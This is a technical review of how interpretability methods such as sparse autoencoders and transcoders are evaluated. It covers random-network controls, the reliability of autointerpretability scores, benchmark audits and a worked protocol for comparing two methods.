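| Causal editing score | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The classification tasks each use only the single best feature, so a random dictionary can do well if a few of its tens of thousands of features match a concept by chance. The causal editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Its score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

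Korznikov and colleagues also drew 200 random live features from each dictionary. GPT-4o mini described each feature from up to 15 of its strongest examples, then classified 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

The paper's abstract claims that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for classification and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The classification score comes from the frozen decoder and the causal editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single version achieved both. Taking the best of three controls on each metric makes random dictionaries look better than any one of them is, just as reporting the best of several seeds overstates a method's performance.

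The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5 rather than zero, because an edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact but always preserves the others. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is a gain of 0.054, a quarter of the fully trained SAE's gain. At layer 19 of the same model and in Llama 3 8B, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so the similar scores there show only that the edits hardly worked with any version.

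The later version of the paper includes significance tests over three seeds, in two models and two SAE designs. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at classification in 21 of 30 and at causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds, a gap that isn't significant could still be real, so it is hard to say from these results that the controls matched fully trained SAEs.

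The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the fully trained SAE, but it is also the least random of the three. Take a random direction r and a meaningful direction f at right angles to it. The combination

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

satisfies the restriction and has a similarity of 0.6 with f. An untrained direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the restriction leaves room to learn a great deal.

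Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point will almost certainly not have a similarity of 0.8 or more with any given meaningful direction, and conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed by combining nearly random directions. The calculation rules out close matches but not useful partial ones. Their tests with tighter restrictions answer the objection better. When they required each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting point, which limits its similarity with the meaningful direction to about 0.31, classification accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

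For autointerpretability, it matters more that both decoder controls have a freely trained encoder. The score tests whether a description predicts when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. A high score for the soft-frozen SAE therefore shows that features can be clear without freely learned decoder directions, not that random features are clear. The frozen-encoder control is the one that randomises the encoder, and its features scored much lower than the fully trained SAE's.

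Korznikov and colleagues also printed some features from the restricted SAEs, including words expressing kindness, expressions about future events and deadlines, and, from a frozen encoder, names of sports teams. They selected these examples from the top scorers among the 200 random features. If 30 per cent of a frozen encoder's features score above 0.7, about 60 of the 200 do, so even a dictionary with random activation patterns can fill a page with convincing features.

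The February 2026 version concludes that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version focuses more on the metrics, concluding that they are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Instead of giving one verdict, it advises readers to look at the gap between SAEs and controls on each metric. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, since the controls scored clearly below the SAEs on some metrics and barely below them on others.

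### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The paper reproduces the effect by running 300 film reviews through a BERT language model with random weights and looking for correlations between the model's activations and the sentiment of the reviews. Without a correction, several correlations are significant, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicts sentiment better than chance. A correction removes the weak correlations, but no adjustment of the significance level will reveal when an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

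The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can go wrong. It may change with the seed or the sample. Even the best available explanation may fit the network badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Finally, the researchers may have measured something other than what they claim, as when they show that a classifier can predict sentiment from a layer's activations and conclude that the network uses that information.

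Random controls are useful mainly against the last of these. They can't deal with competing explanations, which the paper describes as the deeper problem. If a network has two pathways that can each produce an answer alone, one researcher may find the first and another the second. Both explanations will easily beat a random network, and neither researcher will know that the other pathway exists.

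To make such problems visible, the paper treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Its error is

L(e) = the average of D(true answer, answer from e) over the questions asked

where D measures how far apart two answers are. Detection scores fit this scheme. The question is whether a feature is active in a given passage, D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the accuracy is 1 − L. The choice of questions can decide which explanation wins, as it did for the narrow and broad feature descriptions in the previous section.

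From a paper that makes an interpretability claim, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for the following:

- the behaviour and inputs to be explained, the kinds of explanation considered, and the measure of error;
- the error that remains for the best explanation;
- whether the evidence singles out one explanation or leaves several;
- the uncertainty over seeds, data and choices of analysis;
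- a comparison with random or otherwise altered networks;
- the scope of the claim, such as whether it is about correlation or cause.

It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, and studies of what people understand. It also admits that researchers can still choose questions that favour their own explanation, though they would have to declare the choice.

These requests are reasonable, but the comparison with random networks takes more computation for dictionaries than the paper suggests. The paper proposes ranking the real result among results from B random networks. The smallest possible p-value is then 1 ÷ (B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to reach the 5 per cent level. This takes little computation for a method that only analyses stored activations, but an SAE has to be retrained for each random network. Korznikov and colleagues report that each of their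 SAEs took about 12 hours on one high-end processor, so 20 would take ten days.

### Choosing a control for the claim

A control can only test a claim about the part that it randomises.

| Claim | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| The features reflect what the network learned | Train a new dictionary on the same architecture with random weights |
| The features reflect what the layers add to the token embeddings | Randomise the weights but keep the embeddings |
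| Training the dictionary made its features clear | Freeze the encoder at random values |
| Neurons are more meaningful than other directions | Use random directions in the same layer |
| Some features track sentiment | Shuffle the sentiment labels |
| An explanation helps people decide | Show random explanations in the same display |

Some controls are useless for some methods. One of the options in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to rotate a layer's activations at random. For a rotation R,

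‖Rx − RDf‖ = ‖x − Df‖

so an SAE can fit the rotated activations exactly as well by rotating its directions, and its features will be active on the same tokens as before. An equal score after the rotation is therefore guaranteed in principle and shows nothing. Neurons don't rotate with the data. If they remain just as clear after a rotation, there was nothing special about the original neurons.

How the weights are randomised also matters. Training changes the size of the weights, so Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. On several metrics, these networks resembled the trained model more closely than the networks from step 0 did. A researcher who used only step 0 as a control might therefore attribute a difference to learning when it came from the size of the weights.

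In a comparison of two methods, each needs its own control. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Trained network | Random network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Method B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The first column supports the claim that A's features are easier to describe, but the last column gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim that A reveals more of what the network learned. The difference between two gains is less certain than the difference between two scores because it depends on four averages. With 200 features per dictionary and a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error is about 0.04 for the difference in gains and 0.03 for the difference in scores.

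Korznikov and colleagues tested only SAEs, and they consider randomising a transcoder an open problem, since it has a different training objective. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising the language model instead, then training both SAEs and transcoders on the same random network. The transcoder would then have to learn a random function, which may be harder or easier than learning the real one, so researchers should report its reconstruction error alongside the scores.

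## Whether benchmark scores repeat and whether they are right

A comparison with a random control is informative only if both scores are steady enough. A score is reliable if a feature or dictionary gets nearly the same score each time someone repeats the measurement. It is valid if it tracks the property it should measure. The number of letters in a stored description is perfectly reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of interpretability. A score equal to a feature's true clarity plus a large random error that averages zero is right on average, but one measurement isn't enough to tell two features apart.

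### Two measures of repeatability

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose a researcher scores three features twice, using a new random draw of passages each time. The table shows one possible first draw and two possible second draws.

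| | First draw | Second draw, steady scores | Second draw, unsteady scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Feature B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Feature C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With two draws, the usual estimate of the ICC is (M − W) ÷ (M + W), where M is twice the variance of the features' average scores and W is the average variance within a feature. For the steady scores, M is 0.155 and W is 0.003, so the ICC is 0.96. For the unsteady scores, M is 0.020 and W is 0.093, so the estimate is −0.65. A negative estimate means the features' averages differ less than noise alone would make them. The overall average is 0.6 in every column, so a paper that reported only overall averages would hide the difference between the steady and unsteady scores.

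A low ICC can occur when the features' true scores are close together, even if the measurement error is small. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is 0.94. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.02, the same error gives an ICC of 0.14.

Top-k Jaccard lift measures whether the same features rank highest each time. It divides the Jaccard similarity of two top-k lists by the similarity expected from random lists, so a lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones. For N features, the expected similarity is k ÷ (2N − k). With 250 features and lists of ten, this is 10 ÷ 490 = 0.02. Two lists with five features in common have a similarity of 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 and a lift of 16. With one feature in common the lift is 2.6, and with identical lists it is 49.

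### The same features, scored again

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues used both measures to find out how far autointerpretability scores depend on the evaluation. They aimed for about 250 active features from an SAE on Pythia-160M and as many from one on Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and changed one part of the evaluation at a time:

- Corpus: the Pile (the text on which both SAEs were trained), C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub.
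- Draw: five random selections of ten passages from each feature's 100 strongest.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini as the model that writes the description.
- Wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the study used a metric called purity, which is high if the passages that clearly express the described concept also have the strongest activations. Each cell in the table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

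| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected simulation and detection scores, but drawing new examples or changing the corpus greatly changed the scores of most features. A low ICC across corpora can be legitimate, because a feature may be clearer in code than in encyclopedia articles. But specialisation is a poor explanation for changes between the Pile and C4, since both are general text. Van der Ben and colleagues found that even between these two corpora, the top ten features by simulation score overlapped no more than chance.

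They also estimated how much each choice contributes to the variance. In the main text, the draw accounts for 59 per cent of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and the SAE's architecture for less than 7 per cent. The figures in the appendix are 50 and 2 per cent, but the ranking is the same. The appendix's shares for corpus, draw, explainer, wording and architecture add up to about 100 per cent, so they seem to leave out the variance between features.

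Another reason architecture's share is small is that the study compared only three kinds of SAE, while its corpora ranged from web text to computer code. Architecture would probably have mattered more if the study had included neurons. Even among SAEs, architecture sometimes mattered. On Apertus-8B, the average detection score was 0.70 for BatchTopK and 0.62 for Matryoshka, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, although the paper describes all the differences on this model as small.

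On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, while the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Van der Ben and colleagues say that average scores stay stable across most conditions, which is true of detection but not of simulation. With about 240 features and independent draws for each, the simulation averages should have agreed to within a few hundredths. The five simulation averages for Apertus-8B were also in the same order as those for Pythia-160M and close in value (−0.13 to 0.46), although the two models have different features.

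The scores must therefore have moved because of something all the features in a draw shared. The random seed may have picked the same ten ranks from every feature's list of 100. If so, the large share of variance attributed to the draw comes partly from how this study drew its passages, and drawing separately for each feature would reduce it. Shifting all the features' scores together lowers the ICC without changing which features rank highest, but the rankings were also unstable.

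### What this does to "top features"

For simulation on Pythia-160M, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw had a lift of 0.82 with the ten highest on another, or about one shared feature in every three pairs of lists. On Apertus-8B the lift was 0.97. For detection, it was 2.1 on Pythia-160M and 0.99 on Apertus-8B. Ties probably contribute to the detection result. Detection uses yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so scores can only change in steps of 0.05, and many features near the top will have equal scores.

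Scores can change even when the description barely does. For one feature on Pythia-160M, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues chose this feature as an illustration, but they found more generally that scores changed while descriptions stayed very similar in wording.

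A display of a method's "top features" is therefore likely to consist largely of features that were lucky in one draw. The ICC gives an idea of how much of a high score will survive:

expected new score = average + ICC × (old score − average)

Detection scores average 0.62 with an ICC of 0.18, so a feature that scored 0.75 should score about 0.64 next time. A comparison of two methods' top ten features therefore mostly reflects luck. A researcher who wants to show strong features can select them on one draw and report their scores from another.

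Comparing averages over many features is much more reliable than comparing single features if the errors of different features are independent. An ICC of 0.18 for detection corresponds to an error of about 0.05 per feature, which would shrink to about 0.003 in the average of 250 features.

The corpus also determines which features get a score. On Pythia-160M, 258 features had at least one activating example in the Pile, 236 in C4, 223 in the code and 215 in Wikipedia. Only 190 had one in all four. The choice of corpus can therefore shift the feature rate, just as the definition of a live feature can. Requiring ten examples per feature would have left only 143 features on the Pile.

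The study limits its conclusions to the set-ups it tested. It used one judge and one layer per model, scored 100 to 267 features per condition, and didn't test every combination of choices, so the variance shares are approximate. The model that wrote the paraphrases was also the judge. In a small check with paraphrases by GPT-4o mini, the ICC fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity but stayed above 0.8 for detection. The study proposes a reporting checklist and minimum values for the ICC and the lift, but it doesn't address validity.

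### An audit of SAEBench

SAEBench is a suite of tests that many researchers use to compare SAEs. Chanin (2026) audited six of its measures of general quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin co-authored SAEBench, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

In the spurious correlation removal (SCR) test, the researcher trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are male, then removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In the targeted probe perturbation (TPP) test, the researcher trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, and removes the features that matter most to one classifier. The score is high if that classifier becomes less accurate and the others don't.

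Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed of the test. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each have to differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the difference is unlikely to be seed noise at the 95 per cent level. The SAE came from Gemma 2 2B and had about 65,000 features.

| Test | What the score measures | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
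|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | Classifying text with the best feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | The same, with 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | Changing one fact without changing related ones | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Autointerpretability | Predicting activation from descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | Removing a bias from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
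| TPP, 50 features removed | Damaging one classifier and sparing the others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The average autointerpretability score was steady even though the scores of single features were not, as expected if errors average out. For TPP with 50 features, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. These thresholds account only for variation from repeating the test, not from training a new SAE.

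Chanin next asked whether the tests can distinguish between SAEs, and tracked the scores during training. Four of the SAEs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs each with an L0 of 50 or 100, differed a lot. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of ten features.

The fall is a warning sign, but it isn't conclusive, because some features might really have got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* reports signs of wrong features in this model when L0 is below 200, and both L0 values here are well below that.

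For a second group, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with different numbers of nested dictionaries, using three seeds for each. This is closer to the comparisons in most papers, where a new method is a small change to an old one. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than chance would produce: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five features, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

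For nine metrics, each of the three seeds had a different winner. If the winners were chosen at random from four variants, this would happen 37.5 per cent of the time (4 × 3 × 2 ÷ 64), and at least two seeds would agree the other 62.5 per cent. A new variant's win with two seeds out of three is therefore very little evidence that it is better.

### Tests with known answers

A benchmark can give steady scores that separate SAEs and still measure the wrong thing. Checking this requires knowing which features an SAE should find. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations whose true features are known. The version Chanin used in the audit has 16,384 true features, thousands of them arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Feature frequencies vary widely, as in real text.

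Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the true features. The first is the average cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the true directions they are paired with. The second measures whether each SAE feature is active at the same times as its true counterpart.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum test. A method that fails on the artificial activations, which are built as sums of feature directions, is unlikely to work on a real model. A method that passes could still fail on a real model, because real activations may not have this structure.

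They report that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their active features one after another, improve their reconstruction by exploiting interference between directions, without learning the true features. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the benchmark and saw the same pattern as in their own synthetic test. A Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 20 explained 77 per cent of the variance, but the true features had an average similarity of only 0.31 to their closest matches. Reconstruction error is therefore not the most trustworthy metric, even though it was the steadiest in Chanin's audit.

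For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data, using five designs and seven values of L0. Each SAE had room for 4,096 features. He built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, and calculated the rank correlation between each test's scores and how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the test ranks the SAEs perfectly.

| Test | Number of features used | Correlation with the true match |
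|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, mixed tasks | 1, 4, 16 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.82 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but it can't distinguish between good SAEs on easy tasks. With 16 features, nearly all the trained SAEs classified single true features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although their true match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

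At the standard setting of ten features, TPP scores were unrelated to how well the SAEs matched the true features. The correlation was stronger with 500 features, but it was stronger still (0.71) when the tasks concerned rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn, which should not happen in a sound test. On SCR with ten features, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary made from the true features. SCR looks acceptable at this setting if that dictionary is left out of the comparison.

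Chanin advises against using either TPP or SCR. The case against TPP and SCR with many features is strong, because their scores fall during training and also fail on artificial data. The evidence on SCR with ten features is more mixed. Its correlation with the true match ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data, but Chanin notes that he tested each variant with a single seed. This wide range is also a reason to be cautious about the good result for sparse probing, since one artificial dataset may be a poor substitute for a language model.

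Chanin could not test autointerpretability or RAVEL this way because artificial features have no meaning in words. His results therefore show that average autointerpretability scores repeat well, but not that they are right.

### Picking the metric

When metrics disagree, a researcher can often find one that favours their preferred method. The average scores van der Ben and colleagues report for three SAEs on Pythia-160M are an example.

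| | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | **0.756** | 0.658 | 0.545 | **0.633** |
| Matryoshka | 0.602 | **0.678** | 0.546 | 0.622 |
| BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 | **0.554** | 0.613 |

Each SAE comes first on at least one metric, so three papers could each report a different winner using accurate numbers. Some of these leads are tiny, but a bar chart with a truncated axis would make them look important.

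Significance tests don't prevent this if researchers run many tests and report only one. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each metric has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant lead for the new one. With six independent metrics, the chance of at least one such lead is 1 − 0.975⁶, or 14 per cent. With 34, it is 58 per cent. Real metrics overlap, which lowers these figures, but researchers can also vary settings such as the number of features removed, which gives them more metrics to choose from.

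A favorable metric is easiest to find when the methods are similar. In Chanin's audit, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Most metrics will agree on which of two very different methods is better, but their rankings of similar methods are nearly independent, so someone who tries enough metrics will find one that favors their method.

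Agreement with an old metric is weak evidence that a new one is valid. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) present *CE-Bench*, a test that compares an SAE's activations on pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject and needs no language model as judge. They validated it by its agreement with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 SAEs. The first version had a rank correlation of 0.55 with those scores. They then subtracted a penalty for the number of active features, choosing its weight (0.25) to maximise agreement, and the correlation rose to 0.71.

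Because they chose the weight on the same SAEs, 0.71 is probably somewhat too high. More importantly, the improvement from adding the penalty suggests that the two scores agree partly because both depend on L0. Gulko and colleagues also score each story pair by the feature that responds most. A maximum tends to rise with the number of features, so their finding that wider dictionaries are more interpretable may partly reflect this scoring rule.

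### Human labels as the answer

For images, people can supply the correct answers that are built into artificial data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) compared SAE features with human labels on photographs of birds and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The bird labels include details such as a striped belly.

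Their matching score asks how well a small group of features can reproduce each label. For a label and a group, with a feature counted as active whenever its activation is above zero,

F1 = 2 × (labelled images with a feature active) ÷ (labelled images + images with a feature active)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird images show striped bellies. One feature is active on 60 images, 50 of them striped, so its F1 is 100 ÷ 160 = 0.63. A second feature is active on 50 other images, 40 of them striped. Together they cover 90 of the striped images and 20 others, for an F1 of 180 ÷ 210 = 0.86. The procedure starts with the feature that best fits the label, sets aside the images it covers, finds the feature that best fits the rest, and stops when the combined F1 no longer improves. The SAE therefore gets credit for a concept it has split between several features.

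To offset the advantage that larger dictionaries get from sheer numbers, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE with random weights.

A feature can still match a label for the wrong reason. If most birds with striped bellies sit on reeds, a feature for reeds will match the label "striped belly". To check for this, the researchers made pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute, such as a solid belly in one and a striped belly in the other. A second score, TAPAScore, measures whether the features matched to the added attribute switch on and those matched to the removed attribute switch off. A feature for reeds would not switch on or off, because only the belly changes between the two images.

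Klotz and colleagues report that only these two of the metrics they evaluated reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Their control applies a random SAE to a trained vision model, unlike the control used by Heap and colleagues. As with attribution maps, making this distinction is only a minimal test of a metric.

Larger dictionaries generally scored better on matching the labels but worse on responding to the changed images, so the study recommends moderate sizes. Someone promoting a very large dictionary could cite the matching score or CE-Bench and leave out TAPAScore.

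Both scores depend on the list of labels. If an SAE has an excellent feature for wet feathers but the list has no label for them, that feature adds nothing to either score. The scores therefore estimate how many of the listed concepts an SAE covers, not its feature rate.

### Whether clearer SAEs are more useful

Interpretability scores can also be checked against usefulness. One proposed use of SAEs is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to change what the model writes. For example, adding the direction of a feature for cake should make the model mention cake. In October 2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested whether SAEs with higher autointerpretability scores are also better for steering.

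The researchers trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three language models. They scored 1,000 features per SAE for interpretability and randomly chose 100 of these for steering. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

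They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores ranked the same way minus the share they ranked in opposite ways. τ was 0.30, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and was not clear at an L0 of 520 or 820.

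A weak relationship is not surprising, because the two scores test different parts of an SAE. Autointerpretability tests the encoder, while steering uses the feature's direction in the decoder. Measurement error also weakens any relationship. For an ordinary correlation, the rule is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both scores have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be 0.3. Each feature's steering score is based on only five test instructions, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger than the observed 0.30.

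The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This raised steering scores by an average of 53 per cent over the best earlier selection rule, and the scores no longer correlated with interpretability (τ ≈ 0). They conclude that interpretability doesn't help the features that steer best, and may harm them.

That goes further than the result supports. The features left after selection all steer fairly well, so their scores span a narrower range, which lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. According to an overview diagram in the paper, the second analysis also compares interpretability with the gain from selection, not with the final steering score. An SAE that already steered well had less room to improve, so interpretable SAEs could still be better for steering even if τ for the gains is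 zero.

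## A protocol for comparing two methods

A fair comparison of two methods takes about nine steps. Experiments support some of them, and others are ordinary good practice. The evidence comes from separate studies, none of which tried the whole procedure.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the quantity behind it | Good practice |
| 2. Write down the plan before looking at any feature | Good practice; Hinns and colleagues show how little an auditor can detect afterwards |
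| 3. Match the dictionaries | Experiments, including those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on L0 |
| 4. Draw the features at random | Sampling theory |
| 5. Take examples from the whole range as well as the top | Experiments by Paulo and colleagues and in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* |
| 6. Add a random control | Experiments by Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues |
| 7. Hide the source of each feature from the judges | Good practice |
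| 8. Repeat over several draws | Experiments by van der Ben and colleagues |
| 9. Report intervals and every planned metric | Statistics; Chanin's audit found that metrics often disagree about similar SAEs |

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a researcher wants to know whether transcoders give clearer features than SAEs for the MLP block at layer 12 of a language model.

### The claim and the plan

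"Transcoders are more interpretable" could mean several things, so the researcher settles on the narrower claim that a random live transcoder feature is more likely to pass a detection test than a random live SAE feature. The main result will be the difference between the two pass rates.

The researcher also plans to report the activation share. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) does something similar when comparing two kinds of transcoder. It plots their fuzzing scores once with features weighted equally and once with features weighted by frequency.

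The written plan contains the following:

- Dictionaries: three SAEs and three transcoders, each with 32,768 features and 64 active features per token. Within each method, only the training seed differs.
- Frame: every feature that is active in at least 200 passages of a fixed sample of 10 million tokens, with no later exclusions.
- Sample: 100 random features from each dictionary, or 300 per method, which is enough to detect a difference between 70 and 80 per cent four times out of five.
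- Pass mark: the judge, given a description of the feature, classifies at least 75 per cent of passages correctly, averaged over three draws of passages.
- Other results: the same rate on the strongest examples, the activation share, a comparison at equal damage to the model's predictions, and a random control.

The researcher posts a dated plan, then takes the sampling seed from a number that nobody controls, such as the next day's lottery draw. This prevents anyone from trying 20 seeds and publishing the best result. It doesn't stop a researcher from studying the features before writing a plan that favors one method.

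### Dictionaries, features and examples

Both methods have to produce the output of the same MLP block and train on the same tokens, as in the comparison by Mazur and colleagues. Suppose the SAEs raise the model's loss by 0.9 per cent and the transcoders raise it by 1.3 per cent. The transcoders' features might then be clearer only because they leave out more of the block's output. To account for this, the plan adds 100 features from a transcoder that raises the loss by the same amount as the SAEs. That transcoder needs 128 active features per token.

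The frame contains 90 per cent of the SAEs' features and 85 per cent of the transcoders'. A script draws the samples from it.

For each feature, a language model writes a description from 20 passages, two from each tenth of the feature's activations. The judge then classifies 30 new passages: one from each tenth, ten more from the strongest tenth, and ten on which the feature is inactive. This gives one score for the whole range and another for the strongest examples, both from the same description. The script draws passages separately for each feature, so an unlucky draw can't shift all the scores together.

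The passages that activate a feature most strongly can be unrepresentative of the other passages that activate it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* discusses a well-known example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper considers the feature's name misleading because, according to Anthropic's own automated ratings, the median passage on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge.

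### Control, judges and repeated draws

For the control, the researcher trains one SAE and one transcoder on a copy of the language model with re-randomised weights. The same pipeline scores 100 features from each, again with three draws.

The automated judge receives only descriptions and passages, with nothing to identify the method. Two people also rate 50 random features per method, in shuffled order, to check that the judge isn't biased towards one method. If they pass 78 per cent of the transcoder features and 70 per cent of the SAE features, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so this check can rule out only a large bias.

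Blinding takes little effort, but the blinded studies of features had no unblinded comparison group, so they don't show how much blinding changes the ratings. A judge can also know too much about the expected answer. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests interpretability methods on models trained to have a quirk. In its SAE evaluation, the judge knew the quirk and rated how relevant the features' labels were to it. If the quirk were flattery, such a judge might count a vague label like "positive adjectives" as a success. The paper acknowledges that this evaluation is unblinded. It also leaves SAEs out of its main results because high scores on unrelated prompts left little valid signal.

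Each feature gets three independent draws of passages and a new description for each draw. Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features don't reappear with a new training seed, so the plan also includes three dictionaries per method, each trained with a different seed. Of the 100 features from each dictionary, 63, 67 and 68 pass for the three SAEs, and 72, 79 and 77 pass for the three transcoders.

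### Reading the results

| Planned result | SAE | Transcoder | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature rate, whole range (main result) | 66% | 76% | 10 (3 to 17) |
| Feature rate, strongest examples | 84% | 86% | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| Activation share, whole range | 74% | 75% | 1 (−12 to 14) |
| Feature rate at equal damage to predictions | 66% | 69% | 3 (−8 to 14) |
| Feature rate on the random network | 31% | 43% | 12 (−1 to 25) |
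| Gain over the random network | 35 points | 33 points | −2 (−17 to 13) |

The main result supports the claim that live transcoder features at this layer pass more often. The interval also runs from 3 to 17 when the units are the three dictionaries per method instead of the 300 features.

The other rows limit what the researcher can conclude. The lead nearly disappears on the strongest examples, and it may come partly from worse reconstruction. The lead is about the same size on the random network, so the result is not evidence that transcoders reveal more of what the model learned. The interval for the difference in gains is wide, about 15 points either way, because the control has only 100 features per method. With 300, it would be about 10 points either way.

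The transcoders' lead also depends on the frame. If every excluded feature counts as a failure, the rates become 59 per cent for the SAEs (0.90 × 66) and 65 per cent for the transcoders (0.85 × 76), and the lead falls from 10 points to 5.

A researcher who chose a row after seeing this table could claim either a clear win for transcoders or no difference. Specifying in advance which row is the main result prevents this, and reporting the other rows helps readers who have a different question.

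### A checklist and a stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose two tools for autointerpretability studies. The first is a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five fields.

| Field | What to report | In the invented comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and domain characteristics | 10 million tokens from a named collection of English web text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them | 20 per description, two from each tenth of the activations |
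| Draws | Number of independent draws; if only one, acknowledge this as a limitation | Three |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model that writes the descriptions | Both stated |
| Stability | At least one measure: ICC, top-k Jaccard lift or both | Both, for each method |

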